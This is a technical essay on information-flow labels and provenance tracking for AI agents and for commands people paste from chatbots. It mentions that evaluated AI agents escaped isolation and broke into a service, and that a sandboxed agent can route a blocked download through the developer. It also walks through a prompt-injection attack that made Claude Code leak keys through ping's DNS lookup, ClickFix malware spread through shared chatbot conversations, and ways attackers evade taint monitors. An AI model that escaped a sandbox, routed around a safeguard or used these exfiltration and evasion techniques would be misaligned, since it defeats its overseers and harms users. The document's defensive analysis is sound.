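Even well-chosen permissions can together let an agent leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which the attacker hid instructions in a code file. The agent was to read secret keys from a project's settings file and then run `ping`, a command that tests the connection to another computer. `ping` first has to look up that computer's name. The attacker had the agent put the secrets in the name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but `ping` was on its list of commands that didn't need approval.

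With a separate account for the agent, the log would have shown accurately that the agent read the settings and ran `ping`, but not that the instructions came from the code file. Enterprise Security Tech describes the same problem in companies in its report on government guidance that recommends a distinct identity for every agent: a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit log.

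Tighter permissions could have stopped the `ping` attack, either by withholding the settings file or by blocking the command. But if the agent needs one of the keys to test a program and a network connection to download a library, a fixed list of permissions can't stop it from sending the key over that connection. A monitor can prevent this by checking a confidentiality label on the key.

### Adding labels to least privilege

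*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a "gate" that allows or denies an agent's use of a resource. What happens to the information afterward is governed by information flow control, so the paper recommends using labels alongside least privilege.

In NIST's plans, Booth and colleagues list data-flow tracking as an area of interest separate from identity, authorization, delegation and logging. It would include records of where prompts and other inputs came from, and systems could use those records when deciding whether an agent may act. Booth and colleagues also ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether a given user may see the result. A system can't answer either question from the agent's account, but a labelled system can answer both by taking the join of the sources' labels. The join may restrict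 the result more than necessary.

Labels can't replace the sandbox, because a monitor can enforce them only where it can observe data moving. Flowsh and Tether therefore also block routes they can't trace. The sandbox has to cover every route out, including services that several sandboxes share. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were under evaluation and had got past their isolation.

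A separate account would also identify the agent more reliably than the program name in ActPlane's rules, which fails if someone runs the agent under a different name. A tracker could apply the *model* label to every process under the `agent` account and every file those processes write. The label would then pass from the Makefile to the developer's build, even though the build runs under the developer's account.

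## When a person carries the model's output

A label can follow a file from the agent to the developer, but not an idea that the developer reads and then acts on. People often read a model's answer in one window and enter a command in another, and the three approaches treat that command differently. A log of accounts records it as the developer's own action. An agent program's labels cover the answer it displayed but not the command. A tracker in the operating system may still connect the command to the model, depending on how the text got from one window to the other.

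### Four ways to pass on a command

Suppose the project's build fails. The developer asks a chatbot in a web browser for help, and it recommends running `rm -r build && make` to delete the old compiled files and rebuild.

The developer might paste this into the terminal unchanged. Copied text goes into the clipboard, which the operating system manages, so the system can record the source program, the destination and the exact text when the developer pastes it. Most of this information is lost before the command runs. The terminal program sends pasted and typed characters to the shell through the same channel. Many terminal programs put markers around pasted text so that the shell waits for the Enter key before running it, but the markers don't identify the source. When the kernel starts `rm`, it receives no indication that the command was pasted.

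The developer might also edit the command before running it. If they edit it in the terminal, a tracker can observe a paste followed by keystrokes. The join labels the whole line *model*, even if the developer replaces every word. If they edit the command in a text editor and copy it from there, the clipboard records the editor as the source, so the tracker would need to have labelled the editor's document too.

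If the developer retypes the command from the screen, the computer receives only keystrokes. A tracker could compare them with the model's recent replies, as AgentSight compares replies with system calls. But a match wouldn't prove that the model influenced the command, because a developer might type `make` without any advice. The developer might also have read the reply on a phone, where the tracker couldn't see it.

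Finally, the developer might read that old compiled files are the likely cause and write a different command to remove them. This is an implicit flow through a person, because the answer affected which command ran without appearing in it. The advice could also lead the developer not to run a command, which leaves no event to label.

| What the developer does | What the computer can observe | Can a label follow? |
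|---|---|---|
| Pastes the command unchanged | Source program, destination and text | Yes, from the clipboard |
| Edits it first | A paste and some keystrokes, or a copy from an editor | Yes, if the tracker also follows the editor |
| Retypes it from the screen | Keystrokes that may match a recent reply | Only by guessing |
| Acts on the advice in their own words | Keystrokes | No |

A tracker that doesn't guess would label the last two commands *human*, even though a model prompted both.

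### Commands from shared chats

Attackers have exploited the first case. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, a report by the security company Huntress, describes an infection in December 2025 that began with a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two of the top results were shared conversations that attackers had created on the real ChatGPT and Grok websites. Each offered a Terminal command as a safe way to free up space. The victim pasted the command from the ChatGPT page, and it downloaded malware that obtained the Mac's password, took full control of the machine and collected saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

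In a ClickFix attack, a web page persuades someone to run a harmful command, often by presenting it as a repair or a test that the visitor is human. Because the user runs the command, the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the software. Huntress warns that the command looks the same as legitimate administrative work.

The pasted text came from a conversation with a model, but a stranger had arranged that conversation. In the terms of the Makefile example, the text should get both marks, one for model output and one for an untrusted source. A tracker that recorded only *model* would mark it the same way as the chatbot's harmless advice about the build.

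### How macOS checks a paste

Apple added protection against these attacks in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. At launch, MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026) described a warning about certain potentially harmful commands. In *Saving us from ourselves?* (2026), a blogger tested the warning by copying `rm -rf test` from a web page into Apple's Terminal. No warning appeared, and the command deleted the `test` folder.

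Apple's *Terminal and script protections* explains why such a test can fail. The warning ignores the content of the paste and appears only if three conditions hold:

- The user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common developer tools, such as Apple's Xcode.
- The text came from one of a set of apps, including popular browsers, email and messaging programs.

There is also a 24-hour grace period after someone first sets up a Mac. The blogger had just used Terminal to prepare the test, which was enough to prevent the warning.

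The researcher Ferdous Saljooki worked out how Terminal identifies the source of pasted text. According to a summary by acodega, in *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, the clipboard keeps the code-signing identity of the app that supplied the text, which is the cryptographic identity macOS uses to recognise a program. Terminal retrieves it through the private function `_sourceSigningIdentifier` and compares it with a list of 74 apps. Under the right conditions, even pasting "hello world" triggers the warning. Saljooki also found that anyone who has clicked "Paste Anyway" once never gets the warning again, a condition Apple doesn't list.

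The signing identity is a better basis for a label than a program's name, which is easy to change. But it identifies only the app, and a browser displays text from millions of authors. If a user copies one command from ChatGPT and another from a human expert's forum post, both in Safari, the source of both is Safari. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* mentions a "chat agent" as a possible source, but the alert is the same as for a website or an email. If a developer copies a coding agent's command from one terminal window to another, the source is the terminal program, which also displays what the developer typed.

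A second protection examines what a pasted command does. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, tracks the processes that result from a paste into any terminal program. It checks the web addresses they use against a list of known malicious sites and can block suspicious behaviour. Tracking processes this way resembles Agent-Warden's rule that a new process inherits its parent's mark. Apple describes tracking processes but not files, so if a pasted command saves a script that another program runs later, that script may not be tracked.

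Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, examined XProtect in a debugger and found that macOS generates an event for each paste. The event identifies the source and destination programs and includes the pasted text. Because it is an authorization event, a security program can block the paste before it happens, as a reference monitor must be able to do. Wardle turned off some of the system's protections on a test machine, wrote a small program to receive these events, and captured the full record of a simulated attack that used text copied from Safari. On an ordinary Mac, only programs with a private permission from Apple can receive these events.

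### Why developers rarely get the warning

Most developers qualify for two of the exemptions because they open Terminal often and have developer tools installed. Saljooki found that the check for these tools turns off the warning if it finds the folder `/Library/Developer` or any of about 30 apps, including the code editor VS Code. As acodega concludes, most technical users will never get the warning.

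There is a reason for the exemptions. Developers paste legitimate commands from documentation dozens of times a day, according to *Introducing Clipboard Protection*, a post by Phorion, which sells a competing tool. But the exemptions leave the people most likely to carry commands from a model to a terminal without the one widely installed check on where a command came from.

In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* that ClickFix attacks on software developers were using shared Claude conversations to look legitimate. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes a July case in which a customer searched for instructions to install Claude and clicked a Google ad. The ad led to a conversation on the real claude.ai website, shared under the name "Apple Support", that contained a command to install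 malware. Huntress introduces the case by imagining someone setting up a new MacBook, who might still be in Apple's 24-hour grace period and would never see the warning once they had installed some developer tools.

XProtect's check still applies to developers, though Phorion says it can block only web addresses already on Apple's list. The exemptions turn off a dialog but not the paste event, so Apple could use that event to label a pasted command without interrupting the developer.

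A tracker that relies on pastes would need to cover other routes. Within two weeks of the macOS release, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described a fake Apple page that avoided Terminal. Its "Execute" button opened Script Editor, another program that comes with macOS, with the attacker's script already filled in. The victim only had to agree to open it and run the script. Clipboard managers, which keep a history of copied text, can also separate a paste from its original source. Phorion says its product can trace text from such a history back to where the user first copied it.

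### Marks on code

People also carry model output into source code, where it may stay for years. Most projects store their code in Git, which records changes in batches called commits. The usual way to declare AI help is a trailer, a structured line at the end of a commit's message. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gives this example:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
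```

The example `Assisted-by` line in the Linux kernel's policy names the AI tool, the model version and two code-analysis programs. An AI agent may not add `Signed-off-by`, the line in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must add that line, review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The kernel project thus records the model's help separately from the person's responsibility. However, It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who wrote the policy down, made no commitment to enforce it.

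Trailers are easy to leave out. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof. Models generated all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28%) were marked as such. Some early agent sessions used the Git credentials of the machine's human owner. Combining several commits into one can also drop their trailers.

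Marks can also be false, since anyone can type any trailer. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a bug in VS Code 1.117 that credited Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, for code completions that Copilot hadn't made, even for developers who had turned AI features off. Names can also cause false matches, because some people share a name with an AI tool. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, looked for signs of AI agents in fixes for published security flaws and had to discard 29 of 498 security notices for this reason.

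Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested whether code itself can reveal its author once the mark is gone, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They removed the signatures of five coding agents and trained programs to tell those agents' commits from the rest. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the test. At that share, the best detector was right about only a third of the commits it flagged. It relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, not on the code. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages had 73 words and people's had 10, a difference that a developer could remove in seconds.

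Some of the detector's apparent errors may have been unmarked agent work, because the team could identify human commits only by the absence of any sign of AI. The evidence could not settle one dispute over a contribution that added 8,770 lines to a media player with no agent signature. The project's maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only completed lines of code. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that counts based on signatures are a lower limit and that agents should record their authorship when they make the commit.

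Even a correct trailer covers a whole commit, which may mix lines from a person and a model. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble separating AI-generated code from their own, and one wanted a tool to show which sections were AI-generated and what prompts had produced them. A code editor is well placed to record this, because pastes, completions and keystrokes all pass through it, but it has to do so when each edit is made. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that Google's editor logs could be used to reconstruct a file's history but didn't record whether an edit came from a paste, a completion or typing.

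Git AI, an open-source tool, has coding agents report the lines they write. It stores this record in Git notes, which are separate from the commits they describe, and Git doesn't copy them to other machines by default. Because the record depends on the agents' reports, a function that a developer pastes from a chatbot's website would look as if the developer had written it.

Signatures can protect such records from later changes. Attested Delivery recommends copying the trailers into a signed record of how a program was built. The signature shows which build process made the record and from which commit, but the process takes the trailers from the commit messages, so it would sign a false trailer too. OpenFab, an experimental system described by the TODO Group, an association of companies' open-source offices, links the record more closely to the code's origin. It generates the code itself,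 runs the checks, requires a set number of people to approve the change and signs a record of the whole process. That record can't cover code that reached the project some other way.

### Proof that a person pressed the key

Hardware could help with the narrower problem of telling whether a person entered a command at all. Desktop agents can generate clicks and keystrokes that other programs accept as the user's. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) addressed an earlier version of this problem: how websites and mail servers could distinguish people's requests from those of hijacked computers.

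Their system puts a small trusted program, the attester, underneath the operating system, where malware can't alter it. An email program requests a signed statement from the attester before sending a message. The attester signs only if someone has recently used the keyboard or mouse, and the recipient checks the signature. Using recordings of 328 people's keyboard and mouse activity, the team estimated that this would remove more than 92% of the spam that got past an existing filter.

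The attester checks only timing, so it can't connect a request to particular keystrokes. A hidden program could wait until the user is typing something else and send a request then. The timing check still limits spammers, who need to send many messages, but an agent may need to run only one command.

A trusted path closes this gap. The term comes from US government security standards of the 1980s and means a direct connection between a person and the trusted part of a system, which other programs can't imitate. On Windows, pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete before entering a password works this way, because ordinary programs can't intercept that combination. A system could use a trusted path to display the exact command and then wait for a physical key press. Security keys, small devices that sign a login request after a touch, require a physical action but usually have no screen, so a person may touch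 the key to approve one request while a program sends it another.

Proof of a key press would be useful on machines where an agent shares the user's account. If a logged command has no key press behind it, the user didn't type it. But all four ways of passing on the chatbot's command would pass this test. The developer who pastes the command presses the paste keys and Enter, the one who retypes it presses every key, and the victims of the shared chats also pressed the keys themselves.

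The malware in both of Huntress's cases gets around hardware wallets the same way. These wallets keep the keys to a person's cryptocurrency on a separate device, where the owner approves each payment. The malware replaces the wallet's app on the Mac with a copy that asks for the recovery phrase, a list of words from which anyone can recreate the keys. If the owner enters the phrase, a person has typed every keystroke, and the attacker no longer needs the device.

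### Labelling the person, or clearing the label

No sensor can detect whether a typed command began as a model's advice, so a labelling system needs a rule for what people do after they read model output. The cautious rule treats a person like a process that opens a labelled file:

```
label(person) := label(person) ⊔ label(what the person reads)
```

Everything the developer does after reading the chatbot's answer is labeled *model*. This label is correct in all four cases, including the one where the developer acts on the advice but words it differently.

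It also has no natural end, so it would mark unrelated commands, as Agent-Warden's exit rule does. A time limit would help only a little, since a model's advice may shape a command days later and have nothing to do with one typed a minute after it. A policy that keeps model-influenced commands off the network would disconnect a developer's own terminal the day they first asked a chatbot anything. For someone who works with agents daily, this is an extreme case of label creep, because the label reflects the person's habits and no longer gives any information about a particular command.

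The rule also doesn't provide the certainty that would justify this drawback. A computer can record what it displayed, but not what anyone read. If the developer saw the answer on a phone or heard it from a colleague, the rule would still label the developer *human*.

Under the opposite rule, a person's deliberate act resets the label. A command becomes *human* when a person presses Enter, because that person has chosen to run it. This fits how projects such as the Linux kernel assign responsibility, and it reserves the *model* label for what agents do by themselves.

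ClickFix works by getting a person to perform the deliberate act, so the reset would give the attacker's command the most trusted label at the moment the victim runs it. An agent could escape its restrictions the same way without any bad intent. If its sandbox blocks a download, it can print the command and suggest that the developer run it in another window, which is a common and often sensible suggestion. The reset endorses the command for every purpose, with no evidence that the person understood it. In Huntress's December case, the victim couldn't have read the web address in the command without decoding it.

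A reset would also have to be limited to the words the person entered. If it covered everything the command reads, typing `make` would erase the label on the Makefile.

A better system, modeled on the kernel's two trailers, would record who entered a command separately from where its text came from. Pasted text would keep the label of its source, and an edited command would get the join of the labels on its pasted and typed parts. Typed text would start as *human*, with no claim about what inspired it. The log for a command pasted from a model would then show that the developer ran it and that the text came from the model. A monitor could let most such commands through and stop only risky ones, such as those that read private keys and then contact a website.

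This would miss retyped commands and advice, but it would cover the kind of command used in the attacks, because few people would retype a long line of encoded text. Someone who retypes a short command has at least read each word of it, which pasting doesn't require. A short command can still download a long script, but a tracker such as Flowsh would label that script by the website it came from, however the command reached the terminal.

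## When labels spread to everything

Label creep has existed since automatic labelling began. It affects files and programs as well as people, though more slowly. Each join can make a label more restrictive, and the label stays that way until someone with the authority removes it.

### The high-water mark

ADEPT-50 was a system that let several users with different security clearances share one IBM computer. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described how it classified new files without asking anyone. For each job (a user's session), ADEPT-50 kept a running record of the files the job had opened:

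```
A(0) = lowest level     A(e) = max(A(e−1), level of file e)
C(0) = ∅                C(e) = C(e−1) ∪ compartments of file e
```

A was one of four levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret, and C was a set of compartments, which restricted files to particular projects or subjects. A new file received the current values of both. Weissman called this record the "high-water mark", after the ring that water leaves in a bathtub. In Denning's later terms, it was the join of the labels on everything the job had opened.

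Weissman reported that the rule rarely classified files too low, but tended to classify files created late in a job too high. If a user reads a Secret report and later writes a lunch menu in the same job, the menu is classified Secret. The staff who ran such computers feared over-classification, while security officers feared under-classification.

ADEPT-50 did not change the labels of existing files. A stricter version also raises the label of any file that a job opens, since the job might write to it. Suppose all users share an unclassified dictionary. Someone writing a Confidential document looks up a word, and the dictionary becomes Confidential. A colleague uses it to check the spelling in a Secret report, and the dictionary becomes Secret. After someone uses it for a Top Secret briefing, only people with the highest clearance can open the dictionary, although its text has never changed.

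The integrity counterpart is the low-water mark. A program may read data less trustworthy than itself, but its own integrity then falls to the level of that data. For example, when `make` opens the agent's Makefile, its integrity falls to the Makefile's level. LOMAC, an access-control scheme implemented for Linux and FreeBSD, follows this rule.

Under the low-water mark, reading a file doesn't change the file's label, so a shared dictionary stays unlabelled until a labelled program writes to it. But many spelling checkers let programs add words. The first time an agent adds one, the word list is labelled *model*, and so is every program that later checks spelling against it.

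### Five percent of the files

Suppose models have influenced 5% of the files on a machine, and a build reads 50 files chosen independently. The build's output stays *human* only if all 50 files are *human*:

```
P(output is model) = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92
```

The result depends heavily on the number of files and on the share that models have influenced:

| Influenced files | Build reads 10 files | 50 files | 200 files |
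|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A share of 5% is plausible, since agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in Horikawa and colleagues' test.

The files in a real build aren't chosen independently. If an agent wrote one whole component, builds that don't use that component stay *human*. If each file has a 5% chance of being influenced, the probability that a build of 50 files includes an influenced one could be as low as 5%, if its files are always influenced together or not at all. It could also be 100%, if agents have touched two or three files in every build. A single influenced settings file that every build reads is enough to make all of them count as influenced.

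The output of one build is often an input to another. Under the same assumptions, a program that combines two libraries, each built from 50 different files, has a 99.4% chance of carrying the *model* label.

A label provides little information when nearly everything has it. If 92% of builds are labeled *model*, learning a build's label provides about 0.4 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if the two labels were equally common. Where models write most of the code, the figure is close to zero, and a rule against model-influenced builds would block almost all of them.

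Labels on individual source files remain useful for longer than labels on builds. In a project where models have influenced half the files, the other half are still labelled *human*, even though no sizeable build is. An identifier for a single exchange with a model is also more informative than the bare label *model*, if something stops it from spreading in the same way. AgentLoupe does this by starting a new chain for each prompt.

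### Why language models make it worse

With ordinary software, an analyst can often limit label creep by examining the code. If a program reads two files but uses only one of them to compute a result, the result needs only that file's label. This doesn't work for a language model, which computes each new token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GIF* that any input token may therefore influence any output token, so cautious labelling restricts nearly everything that follows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the passing of labels through language models an open problem. Until researchers solve it, an agent's context label works as a high-water mark, applied to the agent's session where Weissman applied it to a job.

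Xu and colleagues looked to the structure of the model for cases where a label can be removed. Most language models are transformers, in which information moves between positions in the text only through an operation called attention. At each position, attention gives a weight to every earlier position. They prove that if no later position gives any weight to a passage, small changes to that passage can't affect the output. In practice, attention gives every passage at least a little weight, so the theorem alone rarely justifies removing a label.

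Researchers have instead tried to find out which inputs affected a particular output. Their methods can help decide whether a model's output should carry the label *untrusted*, a confidentiality label, or the identifier of an earlier exchange. For example, if an agent writes an instruction into AGENTS.md and a later session runs a command, these methods could help determine whether the instruction led to the command. They can't remove the label *model*, because a model's output is model-influenced whatever the model read.

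### Leaving out the input as well as its label

In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method that Costa and colleagues describe as more permissive than the full join. It looks for a subset of the inputs that is enough to produce a similar response, then regenerates the response from that subset alone. Suppose a model has a public manual, a private memo and a stranger's web page in its context, and the user asks a question that the manual answers. If the manual alone leads to a similar answer, the system uses the new answer and gives it only the manual's label.

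Most of the guarantee still holds, because the model produced the new answer without the memo or the web page. The excluded text can still affect the choice among candidate answers, since the system compares them with a response based on all the text. A choice among 16 fixed candidates can carry at most four bits, so an attacker might influence which answer the system uses but couldn't write the answer itself.

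Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *RTBAS* that a simple version of this method has to try every subset of the inputs. An improved version searches by label instead, but still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels. It also labels only a single response and has no rule for an agent that then calls tools.

RTBAS, their own system, handles tool calls and finds the relevant inputs in one step:

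1. A screener examines the conversation and decides which parts the next tool call or response needs.
2. RTBAS masks the other parts, so that the model can't read them.
3. The model's next output gets the join of the labels on the parts that remain.
4. If a tool call would break the policy, RTBAS asks the user.

The last step is necessary because untrusted text is sometimes what the user wants the agent to follow. In one example, the user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. What the agent buys then depends on a stranger's website, so a screener can't correctly leave the website out.

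Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One asks a second language model which parts matter. The other is a small neural network that uses attention weights, scaled by how strongly each weight affects the prediction:

```
score(i, o) ≈ Σ |A · ∂L/∂A|     summed over all parts of the model
```

Here A is the attention weight from output word *o* to input token *i*, and L measures how badly the model predicts the output. The score estimates how much worse the prediction of *o* would be without *i*. Attention weights aren't available for commercial models, so the team ran the recorded text through OPT-125m, a very small open model.

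The raw scores separate relevant from irrelevant inputs only roughly. The team compared 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls, scaling the scores so that the highest in each prompt was 1. Between 74% and 86% of the irrelevant inputs scored below 0.2, but so did 14% of the relevant ones when GPT-4o made the calls and 44% when Claude did. A cut-off at 0.2 would have hidden those relevant inputs too, so the screener uses a trained network to interpret the scores.

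On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and completed only about 2% fewer tasks under attack. In separate tests for accidental leaks, the tool calls it ran without asking the user matched those of a system with perfect knowledge of the dependencies in all but one task.

Masking makes many screening mistakes fairly harmless. If the screener wrongly hides a passage, the model doesn't receive it, so leaving off its label is still correct. But the screener is vulnerable because it reads the untrusted text. An attacker's text might cause it to classify the user's spending limit as irrelevant, and RTBAS would then hide the limit from the model. The attacker's text would influence the call without appearing in it.

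### Removing only the label

Other methods leave the model's output unchanged and estimate which labels it needs. This avoids generating the output again, but a mistake is more serious because an influenced action is then treated as uninfluenced.

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, uses such estimates to audit an agent's log after the agent has acted. It builds a graph that connects sources, such as web pages, with tool calls and saved notes. For each sensitive call, it first checks whether the source's content reappears, even in different words. In one test case, a web page contains an instruction to rephrase a confidential patient note and include it in a memo. The memo repeats none of the note's exact text, so NeuroTaint compares their meanings.

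If NeuroTaint finds no such match, it looks for influence on the agent's decision. In another case, the agent reads in a search result that it must upload all its results to a certain address before running any code, and it does so. NeuroTaint can reveal implicit flows like this one by replacing the search result with neutral text and testing whether the agent would still have made the upload.

The team tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of its own. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.93, against 0.52 for a version of FIDES. FIDES reports any path from a web-reading tool to a report-writing tool, whether or not the content passed along it. But the benchmark contains only the types of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find, and the threat model excludes text disguised with lookalike characters.

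Missing about one flow in 15 is tolerable for an investigator who would otherwise have to read the whole log, but a test with that miss rate would be a poor basis for allowing an action. Attackers can also make some misses more likely. Xu and colleagues prove that removing one copy of a passage may show no effect if another copy remains. When they added two more copies of a value to a prompt, a test that removed one passage at a time correctly ranked the value against an unrelated passage 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% before. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An attacker could exploit this by putting the same instruction on two web pages. Xu and colleagues didn't test NeuroTaint, which compares meanings and so might still find the connection if the instruction's content reappeared in the call.

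Sightline, their own tool, uses attention without removing any inputs. It records how much weight each part of the model gives to each input as the model produces its output. A model can give an input a lot of weight without using it, so a program trained on labelled examples converts these weights into a score. Sightline removes the label if the score falls below a threshold.

The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the owner accepts a 1% miss rate and has examples from 999 independent software projects. The tool picks one input that influenced the output from each project, sorts the 999 scores, and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a new project is like the others, the score of an input picked the same way is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. At this setting, Sightline removed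 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels in the team's tests, depending on the model.

The team also tested Sightline on an agent under attack in AgentDojo, allowing a 5% miss rate. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and an integrity policy using the remaining labels stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over cases that resemble the examples, and an attacker looks for cases that don't. Xu and colleagues show that a model can exist in which an input receives a weight of about two billionths, yet changing that input reverses the output. They found nothing close to this among 11,746 real flows in one model, but nobody had written those inputs to deceive the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly note that if a security check is right 99% of the time, attackers can concentrate on the remaining 1%. If each malicious page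 had an independent 5% chance of losing its label, an attacker with 50 pages would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

### Measuring influence in bits

If a label can only be present or absent, an output gets the same label whether the model followed a labelled instruction or ignored a labelled footnote. Quantitative information flow instead measures how much information passes from input to output. In its classic form, a leak is the reduction, in bits, in an observer's uncertainty about a secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes applying this idea to model outputs, with graded labels for how much information each output carries about a labelled input.

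Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University developed a way to calculate such amounts, which they call geometric information flow (GIF). A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. GIF considers what would happen if small random changes U, with variance τ, were added to the numbers for one passage. The true flow I(U; Y) is the number of bits that the next token Y would reveal about those changes. It is too expensive to calculate, so GIF uses

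```
GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)     as τ → 0
```

In the first line, I is the identity matrix, and the matrix M describes how strongly a change in each direction moves the model's next-token probabilities. The second line means GIF doesn't understate the true flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as the changes shrink. This result has a machine-checked proof.

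In one example, an agent screens job applicants for an employer that requires five years of experience. An applicant with two years hides an instruction in their CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest. In another example, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not their address. GIF assigns no flow to the address, so the comment wouldn't need the address's label.

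The team tested whether GIF ranks injected or private text higher in runs where the agent broke a policy. Using the 50 most influential tokens, it ranked such a run above a harmless one 91% of the time on AgentDojo, averaged over six models, and 75% of the time on a test of privacy leaks. Both results relied on the benchmarks marking which text was malicious or private. Without such marks, the team passes the most influential passages to a language model that decides whether to allow the action, so the final decision is again an estimate.

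The proof also covers less than a security policy needs. It concerns tiny changes to the numbers behind a passage, whereas an attacker replaces whole sentences. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that chooses between two tokens. Let *u* stand for the passage, and let the probability of the first token be

```
p(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u))
```

At *u* = 1, the model is almost certain to choose the first token, and a small change to *u* has practically no effect. The gradient, which measures this effect, is about 0.00000004. But at *u* = −1, the model chooses the other token. A measure based on small changes is therefore close to zero even though the passage completely decides the outcome.

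This matters most for short, confident decisions such as "approve" or "delete". Xu and colleagues tested GIF and Sightline on the fifth of outputs about which the models were most confident. GIF ranked a real flow above an unused input 63% to 75% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for Sightline. A policy that dropped labels below a certain number of bits could therefore miss the inputs that determined an important decision.

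Graded labels can keep a firm guarantee when the program limits what the model may return. A choice among *n* fixed answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, however the model works, so each of FIDES's yes-or-no answers carries at most one bit. But the bits add up, and twenty such answers can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one person among a million. A system would have to keep a running total for the session and stop at some limit, which a long session would eventually reach.

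For integrity, the amount of influence is also a poor guide to harm, because a single bit can determine whether an agent deletes a folder.

### Dependency explosion

Label creep takes another form when security investigators trace attacks through system logs. They draw a graph in which processes and files are points and each read, write or start is an edge, then follow it back from the damage to its cause. *HADES* (2024), which describes a system for detecting attacks across company networks, explains that investigators have to treat everything a long-running process has received as a possible cause of everything it does afterwards. Investigators call this dependency explosion. The resulting graphs can have more than a million edges, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025).

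The main remedy is to divide a long-running process into units of work and to connect inputs with outputs only within a unit. Early versions needed access to the source code or extensive changes to the program. *ProPatrol* (2018) instead infers the units from system calls. In an email program, a unit is the message the user is reading, and in a browser it is one website. If the user saves an attachment, *ProPatrol* connects the file to that message and not to every message the program has opened that day.

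If each job that the scheduler cron starts had its own label, an old backup job would no longer inherit the identifier of the agent's hourly script. Flowsh applies the same idea to an agent's shell by labeling each command separately. An agent's conversation is harder to divide, because what the model read for one task is still in its context during the next.

A wrong division loses real connections. If a program keeps data from one unit and uses it in the next, the graph has no edge for it. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, concludes that existing remedies only reduce dependency explosion and may create new weaknesses. Some methods shrink the graph by assuming that attacks involve unusual events, but the survey mentions one carried out entirely through normal use of Git. Others assume that attackers act as soon as they can. A harmful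 Makefile that a developer runs the next morning would violate both assumptions.

Software builds show how much dividing work into units can reduce false labels. Suppose a person wrote the Makefile, and models influenced an average of 5% of the 50 source files. `make` normally starts a new compiler process for each source file. If each process reads only its own file, an average of 2.5 of the 50 compiled files become *model*, which is correct. Some build tools save time by using one compiler process for all the files. That process becomes *model* when it reads the first influenced file, and so does everything it compiles from then on, an average of about 32 files. This is the same error that Weissman saw in files created late in a job, and treating each compilation as a unit would correct it.

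The last step of the build joins all 50 compiled files into one program, which again has a 92% chance of being labeled *model*. Dividing into smaller units can't lower that figure, because the finished program actually contains the influenced code.

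## Who may remove a label

Because labels keep accumulating, someone has to be able to remove them. Label-based systems needed this long before AI agents existed. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right, and even a refusal reveals that the password is something else. Noninterference forbids both answers because they depend on a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* gives another example, publishing the average of a secret list of salaries.

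A *model* label mainly calls for endorsement, rather than the declassification used for passwords and salaries, because it concerns where a command came from and not who may read it. Jia's *Information Flow Type Systems* gives the example of downloading a program from the internet. Most operating systems display a warning, and a user who runs the program anyway has endorsed it.

Researchers have studied endorsement less than declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands cover it in a few paragraphs at the end of their survey. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011), Askarov and Myers found much work on declassification but little on how endorsement affects confidentiality.

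### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort exceptions by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They suggest asking the same questions about endorsement. For an agent, the answers might be:

| | Releasing confidential data | Trusting influenced data |
|---|---|---|
| What | The agent may log four digits of a card number | The developer approves the Makefile's compile commands but not its download |
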